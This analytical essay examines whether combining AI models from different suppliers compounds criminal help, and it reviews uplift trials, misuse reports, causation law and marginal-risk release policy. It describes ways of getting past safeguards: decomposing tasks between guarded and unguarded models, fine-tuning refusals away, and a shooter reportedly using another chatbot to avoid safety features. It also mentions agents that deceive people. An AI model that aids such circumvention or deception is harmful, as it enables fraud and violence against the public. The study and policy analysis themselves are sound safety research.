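The exceptions were two open-weight models fine-tuned to remove their refusals. They produced immediately usable material in 22.5 percent of responses. One of them, a version of Llama with only 8 billion weights, had the highest predicted score of all the models on that measure, and larger or newer models did not consistently do better. This suggests that producing written fraud material depends more on whether a model refuses than on exceptional ability. If so, a fraudster who already has a model that doesn't refuse may gain little from adding a more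 capable one, as Mixtral gained little from Opus. Mai and colleagues tested one model at a time, so this is only an inference.

The researchers did find that requests with an innocent stated purpose got more help than openly criminal ones, by an average of 0.86 points on the readiness scale. They describe this as an additive effect that does not depend on a particular model's safeguards. But the gain ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across models, and the levels of the scale are ranks rather than equal amounts of help, so it is hard to tell from these scores whether two contributions add or multiply in their effect on victims.

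A version of OpenAI's o4-mini with built-in web search scored slightly lower for readiness than the standard version, at 1.94 against 2.08. The search version may have had additional safeguards, so search could still be useful to a fraudster, but the result shows that a product with more components doesn't necessarily give more harmful help.

The low scores apply to text and to attackers who make little effort to get past safeguards. Much of the reported fraud with AI uses synthetic images and video, which Mai and colleagues did not test. They also had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so experts had to judge what a search would have found.

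Agents that can act as well as write may be more useful to criminals than models that only write. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports tests of nine models that can operate a phone, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most rarely refused harmful tasks, and they were more successful at misuse that looks ordinary, such as online fraud and scams. In the phishing campaign, the agent tool sends the messages but doesn't write them, so a test of written answers would miss most of its contribution. But these tests also cover one agent at a time, so they cannot show what happens when a criminal combines an agent with a good writing tool.

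### From experiments to real chains

The 300 programming exercises differ greatly from a crime committed with several companies' products, partly because the exercises are synthetic. Jones and colleagues reply that no suitable collection of real tasks existed, that the generated tasks were well written, and that success rates between 0 and 100 percent show enough variety to distinguish the models. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but tasks of varied difficulty can still be unrealistic. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the problems it later helped to solve, and a model may tend to write problems it can solve. Any such advantage over the other Claude models seems to have been small, because Llama 2 70B did almost as well with Haiku (39.0 percent) and Sonnet (39.3 percent) as with Opus.

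Another concern is the use of AI graders. Jones and colleagues estimated that expert grading would be too expensive, and some of them struggled to judge the code without AI assistance. They argue that a grader with limited ability would misjudge single models and combinations alike, so only a bias in favour of combinations would threaten their conclusion, and they consider such a bias unlikely. In the hacking experiment, the same weaker model wrote the final script with and without help, yet the grader still preferred the results of the combination. In the image experiment, the researchers graded the pictures themselves, without knowing which system had made each one, and found the same pattern.

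This is convincing for the large effects. A grader that makes mistakes equally often on all outputs shrinks the difference between success rates but doesn't create one, and only a very strong bias would produce a difference of 39 points. An effect of 6 points is less secure. Kaunismaa and colleagues show how much the grading method can matter. When they counted technical keywords, the open-weight model appeared to close 61.5 percent of the gap. When they had an AI compare the answers part by part, the figure fell to 38.8 percent. The keyword method detected only 10.5 percent of the mistakes planted in good answers, while the comparison detected 50.9 percent and agreed with human experts in 88 percent of cases. Isak and Dressman's results also depend on grading. They count an attempt as successful if it earns half the points on a checklist, and acknowledge that a different threshold would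 change their figures.

The models in the original experiments are also long out of date. Jones and colleagues used them in April and May 2024, and expected combinations to become more dangerous as both kinds of model improved. But the interaction term depends on the gap between the models as well as on how good they are. Capable models have more to contribute if they improve faster than unguarded ones. If unguarded models catch up, more tasks become like Mixtral's, where one model can already do much of the work and a partner adds little. Kaunismaa and colleagues found larger gains with each newer guarded model, but they kept the open-weight model the same, so they tested only a widening gap.

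The "alone" figures also depend on how much effort goes into getting past refusals. Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts to get past the capable models' refusals, and they accept that better attempts on a single model might beat a combination on some tasks. They argue that combinations help an attacker of any fixed level of skill, and would still help even if nobody could get past the refusals. This supports the existence of the risk but doesn't settle its size, because each point that a more determined attacker gains from Opus alone lowers the interaction term by a point unless the pair improves too.

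These experiments differ from a real chain mainly in that one attacker chooses both models. He picks them because one has the ability the other lacks, and he controls everything that passes between them. The fraudster in the phishing campaign does much the same with the chatbot and the hobbyist's copy. Jones and colleagues call their results a lower bound for such cases because their procedure was fixed in advance, while a real person could adapt.

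That reply does not cover a product that several companies build in sequence. The developer of the writing app chose the model inside it, not the fraudster, and chose it to make a good product rather than to get round refusals. The companies may add their own safeguards, or rely on the same underlying model and fail in the same places. But they also have a commercial reason to make their components work well together, which could reduce the losses at each hand-over. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who assemble their own tools than about companies that supply one another. Most of the experiments also combine only two models, while the campaign has six suppliers, so they would miss part of any surplus.

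*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) comes closer to a commercial chain, though it concerns protection rather than help. It examines biology assistants that combine a model provider's safeguard with others further down the chain. The provider's safeguard improved the separation between harmful requests and similar harmless ones by 55.3 percentage points, while two downstream safeguards changed it by −4.3 and 0.0 points. An audit of the finished product could easily have credited the downstream developer with the provider's improvement, so the study recommends testing the whole route from the user to the model. On the two routes, the share of harmless requests that failed could have been as high as 51.8 and 40.9 percent, above the study's limit of 20 percent.

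## Whether help with each step carries through to the result

Most of the experiments with combined models scored the models' output. Before that output does any harm, a person has to judge it, act on it and carry it into the next step, and some of the help can be lost in the process. Trials with human participants can measure how much remains. The most careful trials concern biology, because governments and AI companies worry that models could give untrained people dangerous laboratory skills.

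### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with all known AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the newest large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including several at once. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

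The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received only the goal of each task, so they had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked, and the people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure.

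| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption: all three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and practised forecasters: all three core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result: all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Result: cell culture, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Almost everyone failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, but the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

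### Why better steps did not produce more completions

Part of the explanation is that only nine people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. If AI really raised the chance of completion by about a third, from 6.6 to 8.7 percent, the AI group would still have had four or fewer completions about one time in five. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it is evidence against a very large effect.

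The lead at 21 of 22 steps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps within a task follow one another and people who drop out early are missing from every later step. If AI mainly helps people get started, the AI group will be ahead at the first step and may stay ahead for the rest of the task without further help. Hong and colleagues found that a larger share of the AI group began each task. A statistical model of how far people got gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped.

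The AI group fell behind at only one step, the last in molecular cloning, a core task. The models often gave wrong answers there about which materials to use. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. This resembles the bank's fraud desk, where better work on the earlier steps gains little as long as one necessary step usually fails.

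A lack of manual skill was probably also an obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which makes sense if novices need to watch someone do the work. But this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with that task. Some participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, although heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture.

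Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate decrease in the chance of success, no effect and more than a doubling.

If the gain were 1.42-fold on each of three independent tasks, a novice with AI would be 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. In the same analysis, the estimated gain for the core sequence was only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial therefore does not support the idea that gains on separate tasks multiply into a much larger overall gain. One possible reason is that the same able people tend to succeed at every task, so the gains multiply less than they would if success on each task were independent.

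Completing the core tasks was also easier than a real project would be. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so the trial could not measure what is lost between tasks. But models and people's skill in using them have improved since 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate real-world effects.

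The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* includes estimates of the effect outside the laboratory. Uplift is the improvement in a person's results with AI over their results without it. The forecasters expected that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The likelihood could rise less than the uplift even if novices' added skill carried through fully, because novices account for only some of the outbreaks that people might cause.

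### Novices who scored below their own tools

AI helped novices much more in a study of work done entirely on a computer. The AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology-related tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. Novices with AI also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

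In the study, accuracy rose from about 5 percent for novices with only the internet to a little over 17 percent for novices with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study's best-known figure, 4.16, is a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures, but it has been presented as a ratio of accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with the Active Site trial, also presents it that way. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

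That is plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. Most of the computer tests scored separate answers, while the main measure in the laboratory required success at three demanding tasks. The only computer test on which AI did not help was a long design exercise, where novices scored 53.4 percent with AI and 58.2 percent without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI added little because every participant had received the most important published paper on the subject. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

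The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 25.3 percent. On a test of practical research questions, the best model scored 60.5 percent and the novices 42.2 percent. The novices clearly beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields, where they scored 27.8 percent and the model 21.1 percent. That result is doubtful because a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

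Comparing novices with the best model is a little unfair, since they couldn't know which model would do best. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3 percent, about the same as the average model's 41.1 percent. Still, the results show that a person can fail to get the full benefit of good advice. Most participants with AI (83.1 percent) tried to check what the models told them, and about half (51.9 percent) expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the same pattern in research on other kinds of work, where people and AI together often do worse than the stronger of the two alone.

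A person in the chain can therefore lower the chance of success as well as raise it. The fraudster in the phishing campaign might choose a clumsy message over a convincing one, or make a good translation worse by editing it. He would then be less dangerous than his tools' test scores suggest, but he may still be far more dangerous than he was without them. The novices who did worse than the models still did much better than those who had no models. A person is also necessary to complete tasks that require physical work, a bank account or a victim's trust.

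### One model against several

Both trials gave the AI group a collection of models from different companies and compared it with a group that had none. Neither trial compared people who had one model with people who had several, so the results show what the whole collection added, but not whether a second company's model added anything to the first.

Calculating the interaction term for people would be expensive because researchers would need a separate group for each of its four situations. A four-group trial needs about four times as many participants to measure an interaction as precisely as a two-group trial measures a single difference. Matching the precision of the Active Site trial would take about 600 people, and the Active Site trial was itself too small to answer its main question.

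Records of which models participants used can't replace a comparison of this kind, because only random assignment separates the effect of the models from differences between the people who choose them. Participants who are stuck may try more models than those who are doing well, which would make using several models look harmful, but unusually resourceful participants may also try more, which would make it look helpful.

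A newer and larger trial also tested a single model, so it did not fill the gap. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 non-experts who wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some used an unnamed model that was not yet public, and others used an ordinary search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

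In all four fields, the specialists judged that some of the model's instruction matched an expert's for 19 to 69 percent of the plans written with AI. Yet the trial found "material uplift" only in the radiological field. Expert-level instruction was evidently not enough to make people's plans much better than those they could write with a search engine.

Even the radiological finding is about parts of a plan. In the trial, uplift is material if any one measure improves by enough, and many of the measures concern a single stage. For the radiological plans, a separate estimate of whether the whole plan would succeed also rose above the study's threshold. But these are specialists' opinions of plans that nobody carried out. Amazon, whose staff led the study, then changed the model and its filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a second round of tests.

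The trial also tested whether the timing of help matters. Some participants wrote a plan without AI and revised it with the model the next day, while others had the model from the start. In at least one field, the two kinds of help had significant effects in opposite directions. The same tool can apparently improve a person's work at one stage and damage it at another, so a supplier's contribution depends partly on when the person uses its tool.

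### Calculating the effect on cyberattacks

Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack real companies, so Murray and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. For each of nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, they calculated the expected damage from attackers with no useful AI and from attackers with the best AI available in late 2025. They estimated the chance that each necessary step of an attack would succeed if the previous one had worked, then multiplied those chances together.

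Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In explaining their estimates, some estimators said that AI can mislead attackers or slow them down. However, part of the fall seems to come from the method. The estimators often gave a narrower range with AI than the original range without it, and leaving out the highest values lowered the average.

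These calculations multiply the necessary steps, which already assumes that help compounds, so they cannot show whether it does. If that assumption is right, they can estimate how large the gain would be, but the estimate depends on the figures used.

Most of those figures are judgements of AI's effect, not measurements. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five different experts, and a human expert then checked them for implausible values.

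Human experts and the language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. They largely agreed on the chance that each step would succeed, differing by less than 6 percent on average. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, for which the model's estimates were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the experts predicted a far larger increase in total damage than the model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, despite the agreement about each step.

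Errors compound just as help does. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, and if every estimate were 10 percent too low, their product would be 65 percent too low. Murray and colleagues based their estimates on AI's scores in two sets of hacking exercises, neither of which tests the ability to deceive people. Their evidence therefore covers amateur phishing poorly, though that is where they found the largest increase. They also assumed that attackers could get past every safeguard and that defenders would not improve their methods in response.

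The Active Site trial is a rare test of expert predictions about uplift, although in a different field. Experts and experienced forecasters expected AI to more than double the share of novices who completed the core tasks, but it did not. This result is a good reason to treat the cyberattack figures as hypotheses until someone measures the outcomes, though one trial with few completions can't show that experts generally overestimate AI's effects.

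### What recorded operations can show

AI companies' reports on misuse describe real operations, some of which used several companies' models. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian influence operation aimed partly at African audiences. Its operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for news videos, divided the scripts into short passages, and had ChatGPT turn each passage into instructions apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI could not confirm which generator they used. The 50 videos on one of the operation's YouTube channels drew about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared them further or that news media had cited them.

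In February 2026, OpenAI described another pro-Russian operation, whose operator seems to have used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to make images. The operation attracted little attention on social media but placed articles on several African news sites. Those placements, its most successful step, depended on access to established publications, which neither AI company supplied.

The same report contains something close to a controlled comparison. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven short posts in response to a single request, and six accounts on X each published one of them. The most popular post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Since all the posts came from the same model at the same time, most of the difference can't be due to the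 model.

That comparison shows that the accounts mattered, but not that ChatGPT added nothing. A good post may have very little effect on an account with 827 followers and a large effect on one with 600,000, which is what happens when contributions multiply. To measure ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need to know how posts written by people performed on the same accounts.

Refusals also leave it unclear how much an AI system's help matters. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead. The posts that OpenAI found had almost no audience, and none of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views. The campaign evidently did not need ChatGPT's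 help to happen, but nobody can say whether it would have done better with that help.

Some operations don't combine models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT with networks of fake social media accounts. One group also asked for code to automate its log-ins. OpenAI does not report that either group used another company's model. Most of the groups' posts attracted little or no response.

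Reports like these are good evidence of which tools offenders combine and at which stage they use them. They are much weaker evidence of what each tool adds, because nobody can compare the same operation with and without a particular supplier. Even the outcomes are often uncertain. For the dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, OpenAI's estimates of hundreds of targets and thousands of dollars a day come mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Small audiences may also be typical only of the operations that companies catch, since a more careful group could be more successful and harder to detect.

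In its October 2025 report, OpenAI also says it found no evidence that its models gave the cyberattackers it banned abilities they could not have found elsewhere. But an offender can benefit from AI without gaining new abilities. The Chinese-language phishing group in that report seems to have gained better wording in several languages, faster coding and quicker fixes when something failed. In the five-step phishing example, those advantages would make messages more convincing and allow more attempts, and the two effects would compound.

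## Help that could have been had elsewhere

OpenAI's remark about cyberattackers is a mild form of an argument that suppliers often make. OpenAI made it again when a victim's relatives sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to TVP World's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in shooting*, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and had not encouraged illegal activity.

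The argument is that the user could have got the same help from another source, so this supplier made no difference to the harm and is therefore not responsible for it. Another source often did exist, but the two conclusions drawn from that fact are much less secure.

### Whether the user would have found another source

Information can be public and still be hard to find, understand or use. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for people suing OpenAI over a different shooting, made this point about ChatGPT when he said, "This is not someone typing into Google" (Claims Journal, 2026). The trials with novices suggest that whether AI helps more than public sources depends on the task. The internet was a poor replacement for AI on biology problems done at a computer, but people in the Active Site laboratory completed the core tasks about as often without AI as with it.

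A rival's model is a closer replacement for a chatbot than a search engine is, but users still have to find it. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use one company's chatbot. If the company made it refuse them, 900 would switch to an equally good tool and 100 would give up (these figures are invented). The company's argument that fraudsters would get the same help elsewhere is wrong about the 100 who would give up, and nobody can tell which users they are.

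In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the loss. A victim of any one of these fraudsters can show only a 10 percent chance that a refusal would have prevented the fraud. The company could therefore defeat each victim's claim, even though refusing would have stopped a hundred fraudsters.

### When the but-for test finds no cause

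Lawyers usually use the but-for test to decide whether someone made a difference. Under this test, an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Robertson (2009) calls it a long-standing truism that a defendant whose wrong played no part in a loss should not pay for it. How much causation matters depends on the purpose of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. If the purpose is to restore the moral balance between injurer and injured, a causal link is essential. Economic analysts, who want the law to promote an efficient use of resources, can largely do without one. They could justify making a supplier pay because that would lead it to take better precautions.

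But a wrong can contribute to a loss that would have happened without it. Suppose the fraudster sends a victim three messages at the same time, each written with a different tool and each convincing enough by itself. She would still have lost her money if any one of the messages had not been sent. None of the three tools is therefore a but-for cause, although nobody would say that her loss had no cause. Open Casebook's *Causation* gives the usual reason for rejecting this result: if each negligent party could escape liability by pointing to the other's negligence, nobody would be liable because too many people had been negligent.

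The problem arose in *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case in which a fire that a railway had started merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, keeps the but-for test as its general rule but adds an exception in section 27. When several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm" (quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions*, 2022). A defendant therefore can't escape liability just because there was a second sufficient cause. Sebok (2024) explains that this exception firmly adopts the *Anderson* approach.

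The exception is narrow. Older versions of the *Restatement* let courts ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a vaguer test that the third version dropped. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts found the reasons for dropping it persuasive and now considers the but-for test appropriate in most cases, including most with several alleged causes. Weigand also warns against replacing the but-for test in every case with several causes or defendants. Most AI chains would not need the exception. If five suppliers each help with a different step, and the fraud would have failed if any one of them had not helped, all five are but-for causes.

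The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general solution in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it. Any one of the three messages forms such a set with everything else the fraud required, such as delivery and the victim's trust. Without the message, the rest of the set would not be enough, so the tool that wrote it is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two tools.

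The tests give different results when the details of the phishing case change:

| How the fraudster used the writing tools | But-for test | *Restatement*, section 27 | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tools wrote three messages, and any one would have convinced the victim | No tool is a cause | All three are causes | All three are causes |
| Three tools wrote three messages, and any two would have convinced her | No tool is a cause | All three are causes, if a court follows the official commentary | All three are causes |
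| One tool wrote the message, and another would have replaced it | The tool is not a cause of her being defrauded | Does not apply, because only one tool took part | The tool he used is a cause; the unused one is not |

Suppliers usually have the last row in mind. Their rivals' tools did nothing to this victim, and section 27 covers only acts that occurred. A court could still find that the tool was a but-for cause by describing the harm more exactly, as the loss of this money on this day through this message. The drawback of such an exact description is that if the victim's phone company affected the minute at which the message arrived, it would become a cause of the loss at that minute.

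Wright's test has weaknesses. Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress argued in 2001 that it can't separate real causes from alternatives that had no effect without assuming some of the causal knowledge it is meant to provide. It is also easier to apply to fires than to people, since no set of tools guarantees that a fraudster will use them or that a victim will believe him. The test also counts a great many things as causes, including the electricity supply. The *Restatement* excludes trivial contributions to a sufficient set from liability, and other requirements, such as carelessness and proximate cause, exclude many more. The search engine may have helped to cause the fraud without doing anything wrong.

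Missing safeguards are even harder to assess. Fischer, in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, identifies omissions and multiple sufficient causes as the situations in which factual causation is not simple, and a chain of AI systems can involve both. Suppose the makers of the chatbot and the writing app both neglect their monitoring, and the fraudster could use either product. If one company had monitored better, he would have used the other's product, so neither failure is a but-for cause.

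Lawyers know this puzzle from the case of a rental car with faulty brakes whose driver never tried to brake. Wright argued that the driver's failure to brake caused the crash, because brakes cannot fail if nobody presses them. By the same reasoning, if the fraudster used only the chatbot, its maker's neglect contributed to the fraud. The app developer was equally careless, but its neglect did not contribute because the fraudster happened not to use the app.

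### Harm that people do together

Even a supplier that made no difference may have acted wrongly. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended this view in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with an example he called the Harmless Torturers. A thousand victims are each attached to a torture instrument, and each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns up every instrument by one tiny step. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but after all thousand presses, every victim is in severe pain.

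If only perceptible effects mattered, none of the torturers would have done anything wrong. Parfit considered that absurd and offered two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to accept that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer does harm. The other is to accept that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

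For AI suppliers, the first of these answers is often enough. Suppose a thousand small tools each raise a fraudster's chance of success with each target by 0.03 percentage points. No test would detect such a change, but across 100,000 targets each tool would add 30 victims.

Parfit's second answer is needed when tools can replace one another and the effect of each really is zero. He had to specify who belongs to the group that does the harm, because otherwise bystanders could count as members. His rule was that it is the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If three tools were interchangeable, preventing the harm would have required all three makers to refuse, so the rule seems to pick out exactly those three.

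However, the fraudster could have prevented the harm alone, so the smallest group that could have done so includes only him, not the suppliers. Parfit's rule suits people who all do the same kind of thing, as the torturers do. It covers the suppliers only if we treat the fraudster's plan as fixed and ask who could have stopped it. The torturers also know what they are doing together, and their acts have no innocent use. By contrast, a company that translates customer notices for millions of honest people would have to give up a great deal to leave the group.

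Julia Nefsky raises a more basic objection in *Fairness, Participation, and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015). She asks why belonging to a harmful group should give anyone a reason to refuse if refusing would not help the victim at all. Parfit's principle may explain why the group's conduct is bad, but it doesn't explain what a single member's refusal would achieve.

Shelly Kagan tries to avoid that question in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) by arguing that such acts may make a difference. If a shop orders chickens in batches of 25, a customer has one chance in 25 of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that the shop orders one more. Critics such as Mark Budolfson reply that real supply chains have buffers, so the chance of triggering anything may be far smaller.

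Each side is partly right about the three writing tools. If the makers start refusing one after another, the first two refusals achieve nothing and the third stops the fraud. A company that doesn't know what its rivals will do might reasonably expect its own refusal to have a third of the full effect. A company that knows its rivals will go on helping should expect its refusal to have no effect unless it persuades them to refuse too or a law makes them do so. The argument from replacement is strongest as a reason for companies to act together, so it gives little excuse to a company that opposes joint action.

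### Larger and smaller contributions

The but-for and NESS tests only sort conditions into causes and non-causes. In *Causal Contribution* (2016), Alex Kaiserman argues that causation does not come in degrees, but that causes can contribute to an effect to different extents, which he analyses in terms of probability. In *Partial Liability* (2017), he proposes that a defendant should pay only in proportion to how much the wrong contributed to the harm. A supplier could then be liable for part of the harm from a fraud, rather than all or none of it.

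Any measure of a chatbot's contribution to a fraud needs a rule about replacements. If analysts compare the fraud with what would have happened without the chatbot, and another tool was available to replace it, the chatbot's measured contribution shrinks towards zero. They can avoid this by leaving unused tools out of the comparison, but the result then depends largely on that choice.

*Degrees of Causation* (Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, 2009) builds a measure from the NESS test by comparing how often each contribution is a necessary element of a sufficient set. If the fraudster uses three interchangeable writing tools and one sending tool, and needs the sender and at least one writer, seven combinations are sufficient. The sending tool is necessary in all seven, while each writing tool is necessary only in the one where it is the sole writer. The sending tool therefore accounts for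 seven of the ten cases of necessity, and each writing tool for one.

With ten writing tools instead of three, the sender is necessary in 1,023 combinations and each writing tool is still necessary in only one. The ten tools together account for less than 1 percent of the contribution, even though the fraudster needs a message just as much as he needs to send it. This way of counting brings back the argument from replacement, since each supplier's share falls when more companies offer the same help. It might be better to divide responsibility first among the steps and then among the suppliers of each step.

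Carolina Sartorio, in *More of a Cause?* (2020), doubts that causal contribution comes in degrees. If she is right, "contributed more" may mean that someone knew more, took a greater risk or could more easily have prevented the harm. A court can examine those differences, but they concern conduct rather than causation.

### Marginal risk and its shifting baseline

Whether help was available elsewhere matters much more before a release than after a crime. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), recommends judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what is already available. An analyst identifies a threat, establishes how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence of what the model would add. The analyst also considers how easily people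 could defend against the new risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most did not provide enough evidence to judge marginal risk.

Considering how much risk a model would add is a sensible way to decide whether to release it. Withholding a model that adds no risk would deny people its benefits and protect nobody. But even if a model adds no risk, its supplier may still bear responsibility when someone uses it to commit a crime. Judging responsibility means looking at what somebody actually did, rather than comparing possible futures as a release decision does.

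The test also has a weakness when every supplier uses it, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers release a model only if it raises the fraudster's chance of success by no more than one percentage point over what existing models allow. If each release adds the full point, ten releases raise his success rate from 3.1 to 13.1 percent of his targets, more than four times the original rate, even though every model passed the test.

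Two companies can also each treat the other's model as the baseline. If either model alone would raise the fraudster's chance from 3.1 to 5 percent, and using both would raise it no further, each company can truthfully tell regulators that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would return the chance to 3.1 percent. Open-weight releases make the increase harder to reverse because nobody can recall the copies, whereas the makers of closed models could tighten their safeguards at the same time.

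Several companies account for rivals' models in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which safeguards a dangerous model requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The company said that if it used the exception, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

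Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 put a model in its most serious risk category if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model doesn't meet that definition if people could carry out the scenario with existing tools. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival is useful because, if every developer observed it, no two could take turns weakening their safeguards to undercut each other. But a single developer that ignores the condition can lower the standard for the others, particularly if it publishes its model weights.

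A fixed baseline would stop the drift. The novice trials come close to using one, because their comparison groups worked without AI. Such trials measure the total effect of AI help, including help that rivals already provide. But a fixed baseline can block a new model that would add no risk, while leaving equally capable older models on the market. Regulators could use marginal risk to decide on a particular release, and the total risk added since a fixed date to decide whether the whole industry needs stronger safeguards.

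### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Lawsuits in California raise these questions about a real crime. In February 2026, an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account eight months earlier, according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The company banned the account but did not alert the police, and she opened another. The claimants, who include victims, their families and the province of British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of negligence. The victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the attack.

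Until December 2026, ChatGPT was the only chatbot publicly connected to the case. *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots* (Mekelburg, 2026) then reported on a court filing in which OpenAI says the shooter may also have used others. OpenAI says that in October 2025 she asked ChatGPT to gather everything it remembered about her so that she could give it to another model. It says she also told ChatGPT that she was using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, to "avoid OpenAI's safety features".

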